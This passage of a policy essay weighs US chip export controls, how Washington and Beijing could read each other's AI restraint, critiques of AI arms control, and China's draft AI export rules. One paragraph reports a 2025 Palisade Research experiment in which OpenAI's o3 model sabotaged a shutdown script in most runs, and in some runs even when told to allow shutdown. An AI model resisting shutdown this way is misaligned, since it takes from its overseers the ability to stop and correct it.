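Caution and cost are both plausible explanations. Large models need many chips to run, and American developers, too, have to compete for chips. IFP reports that in October 2025 Nvidia had a $500 billion backlog of orders for chips it would deliver by the end of 2026. The decision may also have made commercial sense, because competitors cannot easily copy a model they cannot use. All three reasons could apply at once.

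Suppose Beijing sees a 30 per cent chance that a company puts caution ahead of its commercial interests. If a cautious company would withhold a given model 80 per cent of the time and a less cautious one would withhold it half the time, seeing the company withhold it should raise Beijing's estimate to about 41 per cent. Beijing would learn more if the company withheld the model after a competitor had released an equally capable one, or if it had published its safety conditions before knowing which model would fail them.

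A company's caution about releasing a model does not slow the race if the company keeps using the model for its own research. That caution is also the company's own choice, whereas tacit restraint between the two countries would require Washington to make companies hold back, or at least to support them in doing so.

The United States could show restraint more convincingly than China can. It has 72 per cent of recent AI compute, so a long pause in training larger models would be hard to blame on a general shortage of chips. Beijing would still have to rule out cost as the reason for the pause, as Moscow might have had to when the United States retired submarines on schedule under SALT II.

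### What do the controls buy?

Chip controls could keep China further behind and so give American developers more time to make their systems safe. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows both sides' capabilities takes more precautions when its lead is larger.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, consider a case in which American companies slow down together without a deal with China. This would work only if China could not catch up in the meantime, so they ask what the gap would be if the Americans slowed. They distinguish between what China can do with its own compute, researchers and data and what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, copied models and espionage. They think copying deserves particular attention because it may matter a great deal and seems fixable.

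If much of China's AI progress comes from the United States, it would slow when American progress slowed, even if Beijing had not decided to hold back. That would make an American slowdown safer, but Washington might mistake China's slowdown for reciprocity.

The controls can create time for safety work, but they don't ensure that anyone uses it that way. Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If those companies use a larger lead to develop more powerful models faster, the controls will have done little for safety.

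The controls also keep China from getting credit for restraint. If Beijing ordered its companies to stop training larger models, many Americans would assume the companies had run out of chips. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, report that Tencent and Alibaba have already warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans because of the new rule. Washington has not offered to lift the controls in return for Chinese restraint, so the controls give Beijing no reason to hold back.

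Holding China back may do greater harm in other ways. The Cairo Review argues that American policy has blocked an international safety regime, which would need China's participation. It also warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to a decisive lead, it might act against Taiwan, which makes those companies' most advanced chips. China Books Review predicts that the further behind China thinks it is, the more incentive it will have for sabotage.

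Loosening the controls would reveal more about China's intentions but could weaken the US position. CFR estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If China used those chips to race, Washington would have learned its intentions by giving away much of its advantage. Waiting is also risky. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) reports experts' view that the tighter restrictions give Beijing more reason to develop its own advanced chips. Once China has them, its choices will reveal more about its intentions, but Washington will have less power to limit the damage if those intentions are hostile.

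### Are China's calls for limits self-serving?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article for the American think tank National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China's interest in AI arms control is suspect. They give two reasons for that interest. One is that Beijing intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will make American companies comply while the Communist Party lets Chinese companies ignore the rules. The other is that China is behind in models and hardware, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up.

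To support the first reason, they cite China's record on trade agreements and older cases of cheating by the Soviet Union and by Germany after the Treaty of Versailles. They also consider verification nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and help design proteins without any change an inspector could see. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument. Instead, they propose that the United States restrict its adversaries' access to chips, cloud computing and chipmaking tools while developing AI as quickly as possible.

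The argument that China would gain from a slowdown is persuasive. A country that is behind would like the leader to stop, whether or not it plans to keep its own promises. China's calls for limits are therefore poor evidence of its sincerity. If a sincere China and an insincere one are equally likely to make them, they should neither raise nor lower Washington's estimate of whether China is sincere.

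A limit can be useful even if a country accepts it out of self-interest. The timing of the 1958 test pause suited the Soviet Union, yet the pause stopped American and Soviet nuclear tests for almost three years. The United States needs to know whether it would also gain from a limit, and whether it could detect Chinese cheating in time.

The claim that China intends to cheat is weaker, because it rests mainly on analogy. Germany did evade the Versailles limits, but the Soviet record was more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. Moscow dismantled many missiles under SALT II while allegedly violating other parts of the treaty. China itself says it has kept to the pause in nuclear testing, but the United States says it has not.

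Chip controls also reduce what China could gain by cheating. If it secretly broke a limit on training large models, it would still have far less compute than the United States. The United States could therefore keep the controls and test a narrow limit before it trusts China. China might refuse the offer as one-sided, but that would not prove it had planned to cheat.

Dodge and Hochberg also describe a danger that their policy would not remove. They cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 runs. If more capable models become harder to control, going as fast as possible could endanger the United States even if China never caught up.

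### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

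ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The proposal would therefore burden Chinese companies more than another speech about human control, since they could lose time and foreign business.

The draft is still weak evidence of restraint on AI development, because it limits what leaves China, not what Chinese developers build or what the state does with their models. Beijing could want it to keep valuable technology from competitors or to gain leverage against American controls. Americans may suspect those motives, just as Chinese officials suspect Washington's.

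Washington could learn more from the licensing decisions than from the draft. If Beijing refused to let a company export a finished model because it was dangerous, and the company lost money as a result, a shortage of chips would be a poor explanation for the refusal. Washington would still need to know whether the company and the Chinese state kept using the model at home.
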